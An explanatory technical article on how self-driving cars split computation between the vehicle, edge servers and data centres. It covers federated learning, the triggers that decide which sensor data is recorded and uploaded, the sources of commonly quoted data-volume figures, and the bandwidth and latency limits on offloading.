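# Federated learning and edge computing in autonomous driving: data collection, privacy and the limits of local processing

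## What the car, the edge server and the data centre each do

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates using data from cameras and other sensors. Most of the software consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on recorded driving. Edge computing moves processing from distant data centres to machines near where the data arises, which for cars usually means a server close to the road. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with several separate holders. The two techniques mostly serve different purposes, though articles on connected cars often mention them together. Edge computing mostly supports the driving itself, where the computer has to respond within a fraction of a second. Federated learning is mostly used to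 improve the driving of the whole fleet, which can take days or weeks.

### From a camera image to the steering

Suppose a car's forward camera takes a picture of a street with a cyclist ahead and a van parked at the kerb. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows the route such a picture takes through a complete driving system, which the team assembled from the best public algorithms of the day.

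Two programs receive the camera picture at the same time. An object detector draws boxes around a cyclist, a van and any traffic signs, and gives each box a confidence score. A localiser picks out landmarks and matches them against a stored map, because satellite positioning is too coarse to keep a car in its lane. A tracker then links the cyclist's box to the boxes from earlier pictures to work out which way the cyclist is moving. A fusion step places the car and everything around it in one three-dimensional coordinate system, and a motion planner chooses a path and a speed. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes how the planned path then goes to the drive-by-wire system, which sends messages over the car's internal network to the electronic units that move the vehicle. Engineers call these stages sensing, perception,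 prediction, planning and control.

Cameras are rarely the only sensor. The robotaxi company Waymo also fits its cars with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras capture street signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures exact shape, and radar measures speed and works in rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view.

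Newer systems merge several of these stages into larger networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network fuses all the sensor inputs over time, and another predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Separate software on board then checks each path before the car follows it. The networks mostly pass each other features, which are arrays of numbers that a neural network's layers compute from its input. The early layers turn an image's pixels into arrays that record, roughly, where the image contains outlines, textures and shapes. Later layers use only these arrays, so a car can in principle send features to another computer instead of the image. This reduces the amount of data sent only if the car compresses the features first or takes them from a deeper, more condensed layer, because the arrays from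 the earliest layers usually hold more numbers than the image itself.

All of this has to fit a latency budget, the longest time allowed between sensing something and acting on it. Lin and colleagues put it at 100 milliseconds, with a new decision at least every 100 milliseconds. No regulator had set a figure, but they reasoned that a machine should react faster than a person, whose quickest actions take 100 to 150 milliseconds, and industry publications supported the same number. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds.

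Average delay is a poor guide to a driving system's performance. Lin and colleagues argue for judging a system by its slowest responses, for instance the delay that only one picture in 10,000 exceeds. At ten pictures a second, a delay longer than that occurs about every 17 minutes.

Current research systems aim for shorter cycles. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), a simulation study, perception takes about 16 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle. The study also tested perception at five pictures a second with an added delay of a tenth of a second. At least in simulation, a car can tolerate such stale perception if a fast onboard control loop keeps making corrections between pictures. That loop kept the driving score up, whereas the score collapsed when the car held its last command.

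### Training, running and the limits of a car's computer

To train a neural network, a computer feeds it an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the trained network, called inference, means passing a new input through weights that no longer change. Training needs a great deal of data and computing but has no hard deadline. Inference needs far less computing per image, but it must process every image on time.

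The car and the data centre can use different models. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, a process called distillation. It then installs a student model in the car.

Power and heat are the main reasons for the smaller model. Lin and colleagues calculated that a computer with one ordinary processor and three graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) would cut the driving range of a small electric car by 6 per cent, or by 11.5 per cent with data storage and air conditioning included. At full load the computer draws about a kilowatt, enough to warm a closed cabin by 10 °C in a minute without extra cooling. Chips have improved a great deal since 2018, but developers have used much of the gain to run larger models, and the car still has to get rid of the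 heat. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer, now in use, that shares the vehicle's liquid cooling and has to withstand constant vibration and shock. Its custom chips alone deliver over 1,000 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), and the system processes 13 camera streams at once.

Few cars carry that much computing power. *ParkSense* (2026) lists 144 TOPS for Tesla's older HW3 computer, 254 for NVIDIA's Orin and 2,000 for NVIDIA's newer Thor, though these figures are only roughly comparable because they use different number formats. It also estimates that an Orin-class computer would need 6 to 12 seconds to process one picture and produce a short reply using a mid-sized vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in words. That is around a hundred times the latency budget. Waymo also finds such models too slow for real-time control and uses them for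 slower judgements, such as whether to turn round when a vehicle is on fire ahead.

Carmakers are often tempted to move some of the computing out of the car, partly because of cost. The maker has to buy a computer for every car, including cars that are parked most of the day, and fixes its capacity when designing the vehicle. In a data centre, many users can share a processor, and the operator can replace it next year.

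### Three places to compute, and the delay between them

Computing outside the car can take place on an edge server or in a data centre. An edge server is a computer near the road or at the mobile base station that works for nearby vehicles. It may sit inside a roadside unit, which is fixed roadside equipment that communicates with passing vehicles and may have its own sensors. An edge server has more computing power than most cars but less than a data centre, and its advantage over the data centre is that it is closer to the vehicles. A data centre is much larger, serves a whole country or continent, and is where developers store recordings, train models and run simulations.

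The idea of computing close to the user predates its use for cars. In the late 1990s Akamai began serving web content from machines near its readers. In the 2010s researchers and network operators applied the same idea to mobile devices and began putting general-purpose servers at the edge of the mobile network.

The time saved by using a nearby server depends heavily on the network. *Stochastic End-to-End Latency Modeling of the IoT-Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) cites measurements from 5G-MOBIX, a project that tested 5G for connected driving. Delays were 7.8 to 20 milliseconds when the server was at the base station on its own fibre link, and 53.8 to 150 milliseconds when traffic went on to a remote data centre.

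In *Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction*, Sharma, Akselsen and colleagues (2026) sent short sensor readings over Norwegian mobile networks from fixed points. From a site near Oslo, a round trip averaged 45 milliseconds to an edge server, 48 to a data centre region in the same part of the country and 78 to one in Sweden. The edge server was about 3 milliseconds faster than the nearer data centre, and its delay was steadier. At a remote site with weak 4G coverage, the poor radio link outweighed these differences, and the round trip took around 660 milliseconds to either data centre.

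Only one of these measurements involved a moving car sending images, and it gave the worst figures for a well-covered route. Dettinger, Weiß and colleagues (2025), in *Directives for Function Offloading in 5G Networks*, drove an 8.8-kilometre route in south-west Germany and sent camera-sized images over 5G to two servers running an object detector. The median transmission time, excluding processing time on the servers, was 150 to 170 milliseconds to a small data centre in Frankfurt and 240 to 310 milliseconds to a cloud in Mannheim. Mannheim was nearer, at 75 kilometres against Frankfurt's 137, but light travels some 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so distance explains almost none of the delay. Dettinger and colleagues suspect that Frankfurt had the better connection because it has a major internet exchange. They conclude that sending work to the cloud suits only functions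 that can wait more than 150 milliseconds.

If the car needs a response within 100 milliseconds, a server at the base station can reply quickly enough to give some help with driving when the signal is good. A distant data centre is usually too slow, and both are too slow when coverage is poor.

### Driving now and learning later

When the cyclist swerves out to pass the parked van, the car has perhaps a tenth of a second to register the movement and begin to brake. A later answer is of little use, however accurate. This is why Waymo does all real-time driving computation on board. The company also builds the computer as two independent halves that normally share the work, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. Research systems that do use a remote server keep a fallback. *TURBO* (2025) tested its system on an actual vehicle with a data-centre GPU 600 miles away, and the car used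 its own models whenever the server's answers came too late.

Model training can tolerate much longer interruptions than driving decisions can. NVIDIA, the chip maker, trains driving models across data centres in different countries, and its paper *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes training sessions that last days or weeks. Some jobs repeatedly failed for no visible reason. The engineers traced the failures to network outages of 5 to 10 minutes, added a mechanism that resumes training after the connection returns, and had no more unexplained failures. If a car depended on a server for ten decisions a second, the same outage would have meant 3,000 to 6,000 missed decisions.

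A badly trained model can be sent to every car in the fleet, whereas a late driving decision endangers one car. Training is less urgent than driving decisions, so there is time to check a model before release. Waymo flags poor driving in its recordings, generates better alternatives as training data, tests the retrained model in simulation and only then considers releasing it.

### Federated learning and its two forms

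Federated learning is part of this slower job. A server sends the current shared model to several data holders, called clients. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data, which stays with the client, and sends back a model update, meaning either the new weights or their difference from the old ones. The server combines the updates, typically by averaging them, and starts the next round with the improved model.

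Federated learning was developed for phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, which they presented at a conference in 2017. They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph without collecting it, since the material is private, bulky or both. Driving recordings fit that description well. Another of the paper's conditions is that the right answers should come from ordinary use without extra work, as when a phone's owner supplies the correct next word by typing it. Driving recordings meet this condition less well, because nobody in a car marks the outline of every pedestrian.

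*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened the definition of federated learning to cover organisations as well as devices. The term has since had two meanings, which writers on self-driving cars regularly fail to distinguish.

In cross-device federated learning, the clients are the individual cars. Avent and colleagues give typical figures based on phones. The population is a million devices or more, each round uses 50 to 5,000 of them, and at least 5 per cent of those drop out before the round ends. A given device will probably take part only once. Much academic work on vehicles assumes this arrangement. Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues (2023) survey it in *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* and note that the server that combines the cars' updates is often a roadside unit. In *FLAD*, Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025)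 spread the training of a language-model-based driving system over vehicles, edge servers and the cloud. Cars are unusual cross-device clients, however. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes such clients as small devices with relatively little data each, whereas a car with many cameras is large and collects a lot of data.

In the other form, cross-silo, the clients are between 2 and about 100 organisations or data centres that are nearly always online and can join every round. NVIDIA's system is cross-silo, with two clients, each attached to a large training system, and a coordinating server in Japan. It had been in production for over a year when NVIDIA described it. The vehicles do no training in this deployment, although NVIDIA opens its description by saying that federated learning lets autonomous vehicles train together on locally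 collected data.

Whether the clients are cars or data centres matters most for privacy. A recording of a pedestrian can stay in the car that made it if the clients are cars, but if they are data centres, the recording has already left the car and is in a company's storage with those from many other vehicles. NVIDIA keeps raw data from moving between countries, which addresses a legal problem with cross-border transfers but does little to protect the pedestrian's privacy.

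## Choosing what the car records and uploads

A car can keep only a small part of the data its sensors produce, and it can upload only the recordings it has kept. This selection affects what the fleet's models can learn later.

### What the sensors produce

A camera's raw data rate is the number of pixels per picture, times 24 bits for each pixel's colour, times the number of pictures per second. Waymo's public dataset has pictures of 1,920 by 1,040 pixels at ten a second, or 479 Mbit/s for one camera. Argoverse, another public driving dataset, has slightly larger pictures at 33 a second, or 1.8 Gbit/s. *TURBO* gives both data rates and puts a whole car's output at over 8 Gbit/s.

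The other sensors add comparatively little data. A lidar with 64 lasers produces 9.75 Mbit/s at five scans a second and 39 Mbit/s at twenty, according to *Low-Latency High-Level Data Sharing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicular Networks* (2019). Radar and satellite positioning produce far less data than a single camera.

At 8 Gbit/s, a car produces one gigabyte of data a second, or 3.6 terabytes (TB) an hour. Uploading the data from one hour of driving would take 400 hours if the car's mobile uplink carried a steady 20 Mbit/s, and 80 hours at 100 Mbit/s, the target for 5G uplinks.

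Compression greatly reduces the amount of data. John Hayes, who ran the self-driving start-up Ghost Locomotion, told the data storage news site Blocks & Files that quoting raw rates is like claiming that a phone films at half a gigabyte a second, when the compressed video takes up a thousandth of that. Ghost's system stored 10 GB an hour from eight cameras, which is about 22 Mbit/s in total, or under 3 Mbit/s per camera, less than a hundredth of the lowest raw rate above. Hayes also said that a lidar with 256 lasers produces 10 megabytes (MB) a second raw and 1 MB a second after simple compression.

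An hour of Ghost's compressed video would take about 67 minutes to upload on the same 20 Mbit/s uplink, so one car could almost keep up. A fleet could not, because cars in the same area share the base station's capacity. Somebody also has to pay to transmit, store and label recordings that mostly show nothing new. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, called most driving "quite boring" in *Storage Almost Full* (Amend, 2018).

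### Where "20 to 40 terabytes a day" comes from

Papers and articles on self-driving cars often state that one vehicle generates 20 to 40 TB a day. The figure has a poor pedigree.

The discussion started with a smaller number, the 4 TB or so a day that Brian Krzanich, then chief executive of the chip maker Intel, predicted in November 2016. Gardner Web's *Intel on the Numbers of Autonomy* lists the rates behind it as 20 to 60 MB a second for cameras, 10 to 70 MB for lidar, and only kilobytes for radar, sonar and satellite positioning. Winter (2017), in *For Self-Driving Cars, There's Big Meaning Behind One Big Number*, explained on Intel's behalf that the "day" meant about an hour and a half of driving, roughly what a typical person does. That works out to about 740 MB a second. At Krzanich's rates, a car would need about eleven cameras at the top of the range, plus a lidar, to produce that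 much.

The number grew as others repeated it, and some units changed from megabytes to megabits. *A Perspective on the Challenges and Opportunities for Privacy-Aware Big Transportation Data* (2018) credited Krzanich with 40 TB for every eight hours of driving, and with camera rates in megabits instead of megabytes, which are eight times as large. *HydraSpace*, a 2020 paper by Wang, Liu and Shi on storage for self-driving cars, opens with "between 20TB and 40TB per day" and cites a feature in the trade magazine Auto Tech Review. The survey *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) cites the same feature. For its sensor rates, *HydraSpace* relies partly on an article by a marketing director at Quantum, which sells data storage. The article also appears as Intertraffic's *Data storage is the key to autonomous vehicles' future*. Here too, the megabytes have become megabits.

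As a result, the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The six cameras and one lidar on its test platform would produce 430 Mbit/s at the highest rates the paper lists, or 4.6 TB in 24 hours of continuous use. If the rates were in megabytes, as Krzanich originally gave them, the same sensors would take about 13 hours to produce 20 TB and nearly 26 hours to produce 40 TB.

A test car on a long shift could still produce 20 to 40 TB. If it records 8 Gbit/s uncompressed, it reaches 20 TB in five and a half hours and 40 TB in eleven. Winter's rate over an eight-hour shift gives 21 TB, which may be how the figure of 4 TB became 20 TB, although none of these works shows the step. The average American private car is driven for only about 54 minutes per working day, according to Cisco's *Connected Car The Driven Hour*. At 8 Gbit/s, that produces 3.2 TB of raw data, or 9 GB if the car compresses its video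 as Ghost did.

Companies that sell storage or data services supplied many of the competing estimates. Tocco (2019), in *Beyond the data tide*, also writing for Quantum, gives 5 to 20 TB a day per test vehicle. Baldwin (2019), in a white paper for the supplier AutonomouStuff, gives 8 to 20 TB a day and sometimes 20 TB in an hour. Amend's article, which relies on an interview with the storage maker Dell EMC, gives 30 TB a day and calls this 3,000 times Twitter's daily 100 GB, though it is 300 times. In the same article, the technology chief of Aptiv, a supplier that had to store such data, said it kept about 2 TB a day. A daily volume is hard to interpret without knowing the hours driven, the number of cameras and whether the video was compressed.

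### From the rolling buffer to the label

Suppose a customer's car approaches the cyclist and the parked van from the earlier example, and the driver brakes hard. A typical collection system handles the event in this order.

The car always keeps the most recent sensor data in a memory buffer, overwriting the oldest data with the newest. Without this buffer, a recording triggered by braking would start too late to show why the driver braked.

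Triggers are small programs that monitor the data and determine whether to save the buffer and the seconds that follow. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three kinds. Rule-based triggers compare a signal with a threshold, for example braking force, steering angle or time to collision, which is the gap to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. Semantic triggers react to content, such as a cyclist next to a van. Error-based triggers react when something differs from the system's prediction. A driver taking over from the automation is an obvious signal of such an error, and a low confidence score from the object detector is a common substitute when nobody intervenes.

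Shadow mode is the most elaborate of the error-based triggers. A second driving model runs silently in the car, receives the same sensor data and computes what it would do, but has no connection to the steering or brakes. If the driver brakes and the silent model would have kept going, the car saves the clip. This lets a developer test a new model on real roads without letting it drive, but the car needs enough spare computing power to run it. A disagreement does not show whether the driver or the model was right, since the driver may have stopped to let out a passenger. The recording also does not show what would have happened if the silent model had been driving, because the traffic reacted to the driver.

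Developers change the triggers as their needs change. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes letting an engineer describe the scene they want in ordinary words and having a language model translate the request into a trigger that vehicles can run. The trigger has to stay simple because it shares the car's computer with the driving software.

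Several triggers may fire on one trip, so the car or the fleet's server gives each clip a priority. A parked car can rank its clips more thoroughly. Hayes noted that private cars stand idle for 20 to 23 hours a day and can use that time to review their recordings again.

The car can also thin out the data it keeps. *AVS* (Wang, He and Shi, 2025) describes a storage system for self-driving vehicles that divides the space around the car into cubes and replaces all the lidar points in each cube with their average. In a test on 11 recorded drives, cubes 20 centimetres wide shrank the files to 24 per cent of their original size. A program that reconstructs the car's path from the lidar did as well as before, with an average error of 1.75 metres, against 1.83 with the full data. With cubes one metre wide, the error rose to about 30 metres. Path reconstruction depends on walls and kerbs, though,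 so these results do not show that a detector trained on the thinned data would recognise small objects equally well. The system also drops camera pictures that nearly match the one before, as most do at a red light.

**Upload.** Private cars upload the data they select over home Wi-Fi or the mobile network, whichever is cheaper. Ghost aimed to upload less than 1 per cent of what its cars observed. One per cent of their compressed video is 100 MB per hour of driving, which takes 40 seconds to upload at 20 Mbit/s. Test cars are too expensive to leave idle during uploads, so, according to Hayes, companies tend to swap the drives at the depot and keep data in the car for no more than 12 hours.

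**Filtering and labelling.** At the data centre, software searches the uploads again, and people then mark the objects in the chosen clips. Kognic's *Scaling curation for fleet data* argues that the search is not enough on its own. An engineer may want scenes where the light has just turned green for cars and a pedestrian starts to cross too late. The search returns plenty of green lights and pedestrians, but few scenes with both. Kognic recommends that people first answer a few yes-or-no questions about each clip. Kognic sells labelling services, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this, but Waymo's experience also supports the recommendation.

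### What developers collect

Waymo automatically searched 6,391,012 miles of recorded driving for rare cases, using fixed rules and a vision-language model. The search matched 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent, according to *WOD-E2E* (2025), the paper on the resulting public dataset. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) describes a similar method at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, which built its dataset of difficult scenes by mining a large database and then filtering the results by hand. Both companies chose from data they had already recorded, which a maker of private cars mostly cannot do.

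Tesla treats its own test cars and its customers' cars differently. Its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) states that the test cars record images and video of their surroundings and send the files to Tesla's servers. According to a table on Tesla's support pages, camera recordings from customers' cars stay in the vehicle unless the owner has opted in to data sharing, and recordings shared this way are not linked to the owner's account. After a safety-critical event such as a collision, Tesla may receive recordings that are linked to the account. It receives speed and mileage data for fleet analysis even without the opt-in. People outside the car have no setting to control whether recordings of them are shared.

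Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* describes the clips Tesla uses for fleet learning as "several MBs" in size and collected "only in limited scenarios". At Ghost's level of compression, 5 MB would hold about 14 seconds from one camera or 2 seconds from eight. Tesla also warns that its data may not capture an entire event. The disclosure names collisions, software failures and service requests as examples of events that trigger data collection, but does not list the triggers for fleet learning.

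The journalist Pennington (2026) reports that vehicles in everyday use have an even tighter limit of about 30 seconds of stored data for every five hours of driving, or one second in 600. Development cars are again the exception, at up to 22 TB a day each.

In 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, sought a patent on a more active arrangement. Niu and Gaikaiwari, in *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data*, describe a central system that sends triggers to the cars and tells them which data to transmit first. If the priority is high enough, the car receives an order to stop driving and process the data. Cruise may have sought the patent without ever building the system, but the idea makes sense for a robotaxi, which has no owner to take home and only one computer for both driving and processing data.

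### What selection misses

Every trigger depends on a detectable sign that a moment matters, and a model's worst mistakes may not produce one. *TURBO* includes a street scene in which a small object detector finds two nearby vehicles but misses a pedestrian at the side of the road. A larger detector finds all three. If the small detector proposes no box for the pedestrian, there is no low confidence score to set off a trigger. If the driver sees the pedestrian but has no reason to brake, the driver also does what the model running in the background would have done, so there is no disagreement to set off a trigger either, and the car overwrites the recording in its buffer.

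For that reason, some uploads should be random. The data centre can run a model too large for the car on these clips and look for objects that the car's model missed. Random selection can also be hard to beat. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared ways of choosing training data from an existing collection. With a budget of 2,400, choosing the data the model was least certain about gave an overall driving score of 88.95, compared with 89.42 for random choice and 90.31 for the best method. Low confidence is among the most popular triggers for uploads, and here it did slightly worse than random choice, although the differences are small and the selection took place offline.

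There is a clear economic case for filtering recordings in the car. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) argues that sorting them afterwards wastes storage and labelling effort, and proposes a framework that filters them on board by novelty, uncertainty or danger. The savings are easy to measure in gigabytes, but it is much harder to measure what is lost by discarding recordings, because that requires a second fleet, or at least a few cars, that keeps everything for comparison.

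Discarded data also can't help answer questions that engineers think of later. Aptiv's technology chief called the industry's habit of saving everything "brute force", but gave a good reason for it: fixing one part of the software can cause problems in another, and engineers then need the old data to find out why. For example, a new model may handle cyclists better but ordinary lane changes worse. If the triggers saved only recordings of cyclists, engineers will have no recordings of lane changes to test it on.

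Fixed triggers have a further weakness, which Reis and colleagues set out in detail. A trigger judges each moment alone, so it saves the thousandth hard braking at the same junction as readily as the first. They propose to judge a moment by what the dataset still lacks. The car computes a value

ψ = V(θ̂, θ*, z)

where z is a compact description of the new moment, θ̂ an estimate of what the dataset already contains, and θ* the desired contents. V is high if adding the moment would bring θ̂ closer to θ*. If the developer wants 5 per cent of clips to show cyclists at night and has 1 per cent, such a clip scores well until the gap closes. Reis and colleagues leave testing on real vehicles to later work. In a fleet, every car would also need a recent copy of θ̂, or a thousand cars would all fill the same gap during the same snowstorm.

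A dataset built in any of these ways overrepresents rare cases. They made up about 0.03 per cent of Waymo's miles but 30 per cent of the miles its search returned, roughly 900 times their share of the original driving. This helps with training, since a model needs many examples of a difficult scene, but it makes the dataset misleading for estimating risk. A model trained only on such data could also learn to expect difficult scenes too often. The 0.03 per cent is not the true frequency of rare cases either, because it includes only those the search found. Reviewers checked the 6,888 miles the search returned, which revealed its false alarms, but they did not check the other 6.38 million miles, so the number of rare cases it missed is unknown.

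A developer that knows the odds of selection can correct for them with a standard statistical method. If a car keeps every minute with a trigger and a random one in 10,000 of the rest, counting each random minute 10,000 times restores the proportions of ordinary driving, although the estimate will be rough for anything that appears in only a few random minutes. This method can't correct for cars that send no recordings. Tesla's fleet-learning clips come only from owners who opted in, and the company notes that weak connectivity can limit what it receives, so roads with poor coverage may be missing from the data.

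## Splitting the driving computation between car and server

The best driving models often need a more powerful computer than the one in the car. One way around this is offloading, which means running part of the computation on a server. The car sends data over its uplink, the vehicle-to-network part of its mobile connection, and the server finishes the computation and returns the result. The developer has to decide how much of the computation the car should do before sending data.

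### What the car can send

Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, calculated how much bandwidth and on-board hardware a car needs under different ways of splitting the driving computation with a server. The car can send its sensor data after ordinary compression, or run the network's early image layers and send compressed features. It can also run nearly the whole network and send a compact summary of the scene, which the last layers, on the server, use to compute a path.

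They applied these options to three sizes of model. The smallest is a compact end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a path without using language. The largest is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, can reason in words and outputs driving actions. The table shows the computing power, in TOPS, that each option leaves in the car.

| What the car sends | Uplink | Compact end-to-end model | Vision-language model | Vision-language-action model |
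|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | 100 Mbit/s | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Features | 25 Mbit/s | 16 | 226 | 550 |
| Scene summary | 3 Mbit/s | 82 | 1,194 | 2,900 |
| Nothing | none | 85 | 1,235 | 3,000 |

To send less data, a car has to do more of the computation itself, because the network condenses the data layer by layer. The input is millions of pixel values and the output is a path that a few hundred numbers can describe, so the car has to run most of the layers before it has something small to send. For each decision, the vision-language-action model needs about 60 trillion operations: 11 trillion in the early image layers, 47 trillion in a large encoder and 2 trillion in the decoder, which writes out the reasoning and the path. The car performs 11 trillion of these operations if it sends features from the image layers and 58 trillion if it sends the encoder's summary, which leaves only 2 trillion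 for the server.

At ten decisions a second, 11 trillion operations per decision come to 110 trillion operations a second. Chip makers quote speeds for 8-bit numbers, which are twice the speeds for the 16-bit numbers in this model, so the car needs a chip rated at 220 TOPS or more. The figure of 550 TOPS implies that the chip reaches 40 per cent of its rated speed. By this estimate, NVIDIA's Orin, rated at 254 TOPS, can run the compact model alone but can't produce the features for the largest one. The newer Thor, rated at 2,000 TOPS, could send features but not summaries.

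The bandwidth figures deserve some suspicion. The "raw" option assumes compressed video. Six high-definition cameras at 30 pictures a second produce about 9 Gbit/s, but the calculation allows only 30 to 120 Mbit/s for them after compression. The allowance for features is even smaller, at 25 Mbit/s. At ten decisions a second, that is about 310 KB per decision for all the cameras together.

*Joint Quantization and Dynamic Partitioning for Context-Aware Edge Vision Transformers* (Zhu, Jain and colleagues, 2026) divides a 12-layer image network between a small computer and a larger one, and produces much larger features. Cutting the network after the third layer produced 1.8 MB for a single stream, while cutting it after the eighth produced 2.4 MB, so a later cut does not always send less data. Storing the values in 8 bits instead of 16 reduced the 1.8 MB to 0.9 MB. Sent ten times a second, that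 is still 72 Mbit/s, nearly three times what Parsa and colleagues allow for a whole car. Sending features therefore depends on much stronger compression than this.

The latencies in the same study are less useful. Sending 1.8 MB over its fastest link, 27 Mbit/s, takes about 530 ms, but the reported total latency for that split is 44 ms.

### How fast the link has to be

*TURBO* gives a simple rule for whether an answer from a server can arrive in time:

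time = execution + round trip + data size / bandwidth

Execution covers all the computing, including compressing and unpacking the data. The round trip is the delay that even a tiny message would meet. Setting the total time equal to the deadline and solving for bandwidth gives the slowest link that still works:

minimum bandwidth = data size / (deadline − execution − round trip)

The project uses a deadline of 150 ms for object detection. If the round trip takes 20 ms and execution takes 40 ms, 90 ms remain to send the picture. The execution time is realistic, since two mid-sized detectors took 35 and 45 ms on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. An uncompressed picture of 1,920 by 1,280 pixels is 59 Mbit, so sending it in 90 ms requires 656 Mbit/s for one camera, more than six times the target for a 5G uplink. A compressed picture from the project's road test was 19 KB, or 0.152 Mbit,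 which requires 1.7 Mbit/s.

The required bandwidth depends as much on the time left to send a picture as on the picture's size. If the round trip grows from 20 to 60 ms, only 50 ms remain, so the uncompressed picture needs 1,180 Mbit/s and the compressed one 3 Mbit/s. With a 110 ms round trip, no time remains, and no amount of bandwidth will help. A better model also leaves less time because it takes longer to run. The project's largest detector takes 116 ms on the H100, which leaves 14 ms and raises the requirement for the uncompressed picture to 4.2 Gbit/s.

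The rule also means that a camera gains nothing from slightly less than its minimum bandwidth. If two cameras each need 10 Mbit/s and the link carries 15, an equal split gives each camera 7.5 Mbit/s, and both answers arrive too late. Giving one camera 10 Mbit/s produces one useful answer. Ordinary network software tends to split the link equally, so the project wrote its own allocator. Twice a second, it measures the link and works out which cameras should use a server, with which model and how much compression. This calculation takes about 14 ms.

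### Better detection in simulation and on the road

Splitting the computation lets the car use a better detector than it can run itself. On an Orin, the largest detector takes over 2.3 seconds per picture for the neural network alone, compared with 91 ms on the H100. The car can run only a small detector within its deadline, and it keeps that one running as a fallback.

In simulation, *TURBO* processed recorded drives from Waymo's public dataset, using five cameras and a program that predicts how other road users will move. The score was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 per cent and measures how well a model finds and labels objects. Predicted positions were scored with a similar measure. Averaged over the six tasks, the system scored up to 15.6 percentage points higher than the car's own models, and up to 10 points higher at 150 Mbit/s with a 20 ms round trip. An earlier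 approach that used the server without managing bandwidth gained less than 2 points.

Some of that gain requires sending little data. Motion prediction needs only a list of objects and their recent tracks, at most about 146 kilobits in nearly all scenes, while the camera tasks need much more. The server's motion prediction model scores 40 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the car's. Because motion prediction is one of six tasks, this 18-point improvement adds 3 points to the average. The simulation doesn't measure how the car would have driven, because it uses recordings, which don't change when the car makes a better decision. The average over all cameras also gives a car missed behind the vehicle the same weight as one missed in front.

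For the road test, the team fitted a Ford Explorer with three webcams, a laptop and a consumer mobile hotspot, and drove for two hours on freeways and through neighbourhoods. People did all the driving, and the system only detected objects. Upload speeds were poor and erratic, ranging from 0.8 Mbit/s at the 5th percentile to 56 Mbit/s at the 95th. Round-trip times ranged from about 60 ms to several hundred. The team suspected its antenna was at fault, and the server was also far away.

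During a good five-minute window, 88 per cent of requests received answers in time. The front camera had a better model 76 per cent of the time and the left camera 86 per cent. The right camera never had one, because it sees fewer cars and the allocator prioritised the other two. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 points. This figure seems to combine each model's accuracy on earlier data with the share of answers that arrived in time, since there is no report of anyone labelling the images from the drive.

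In one request from the test, sending the 19 KB picture took 5.6 ms, and the round trip took 58.9 ms. When the car compresses its pictures this much, more bandwidth saves little time, and a closer server would help more.

A success rate of 88 per cent is good enough when the server's answer is an optional improvement, but a car that depended on the server would miss about one answer in eight, even in a period chosen for its good network. Parsa and colleagues allow at most one late answer in 100,000. At ten decisions a second, that is one late answer every 2 hours and 47 minutes of driving.

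### What compression discards

JPEG compression saves space by dropping fine detail that people rarely notice. A detector may need that detail, since a distant pedestrian can be only a few dozen pixels tall. *TURBO* tested JPEG at four quality settings alongside PNG, which is lossless but saves less space. Stronger JPEG compression greatly reduced the amount of data but also lowered accuracy. An average score does not show which objects the detector missed, however. If they were mostly small and far away, the loss matters more on a fast road than the average suggests.

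The information lost in features depends on what the early layers were trained to detect. If developers trained them to find vehicles and people, the features may no longer contain the handwriting on a detour sign, and the server can't recover it. Rounding the numbers also lowers accuracy. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, using 8 bits throughout lowered detection accuracy from 79.2 per cent to between 74.3 and 74.8 per cent. Keeping the more sensitive layers at 16 bits recovered about a percentage point.

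Sending features requires the car's half and the server's half of the network to match, so a developer who retrains the early layers must update the cars and the servers together. A server that receives features from several cars can combine their views, but the features can still reveal something about the people in the pictures.

Sending the server only a summary carries the greatest risk. In the street scene from the previous section, the small detector missed a pedestrian whom the large one found. If the car sends the picture, the server can run the large detector and find the pedestrian, but if it sends only the small detector's list of objects, the server receives two vehicles and an empty pavement, and even an excellent planner won't account for the pedestrian. The encoder that Parsa and colleagues leave in the car is far better than a small detector, but the server still can't recover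 anything the encoder dropped.

### A city of cars on one network

Self-driving cars in a city have to share base stations. New York has about 2.2 million registered vehicles, and Parsa and colleagues estimate that it has 10,000 cell sites. They assume that 45 per cent of self-driving cars are on the road at any moment, so each percentage point of the city's vehicles that becomes self-driving would add about one active car per cell.

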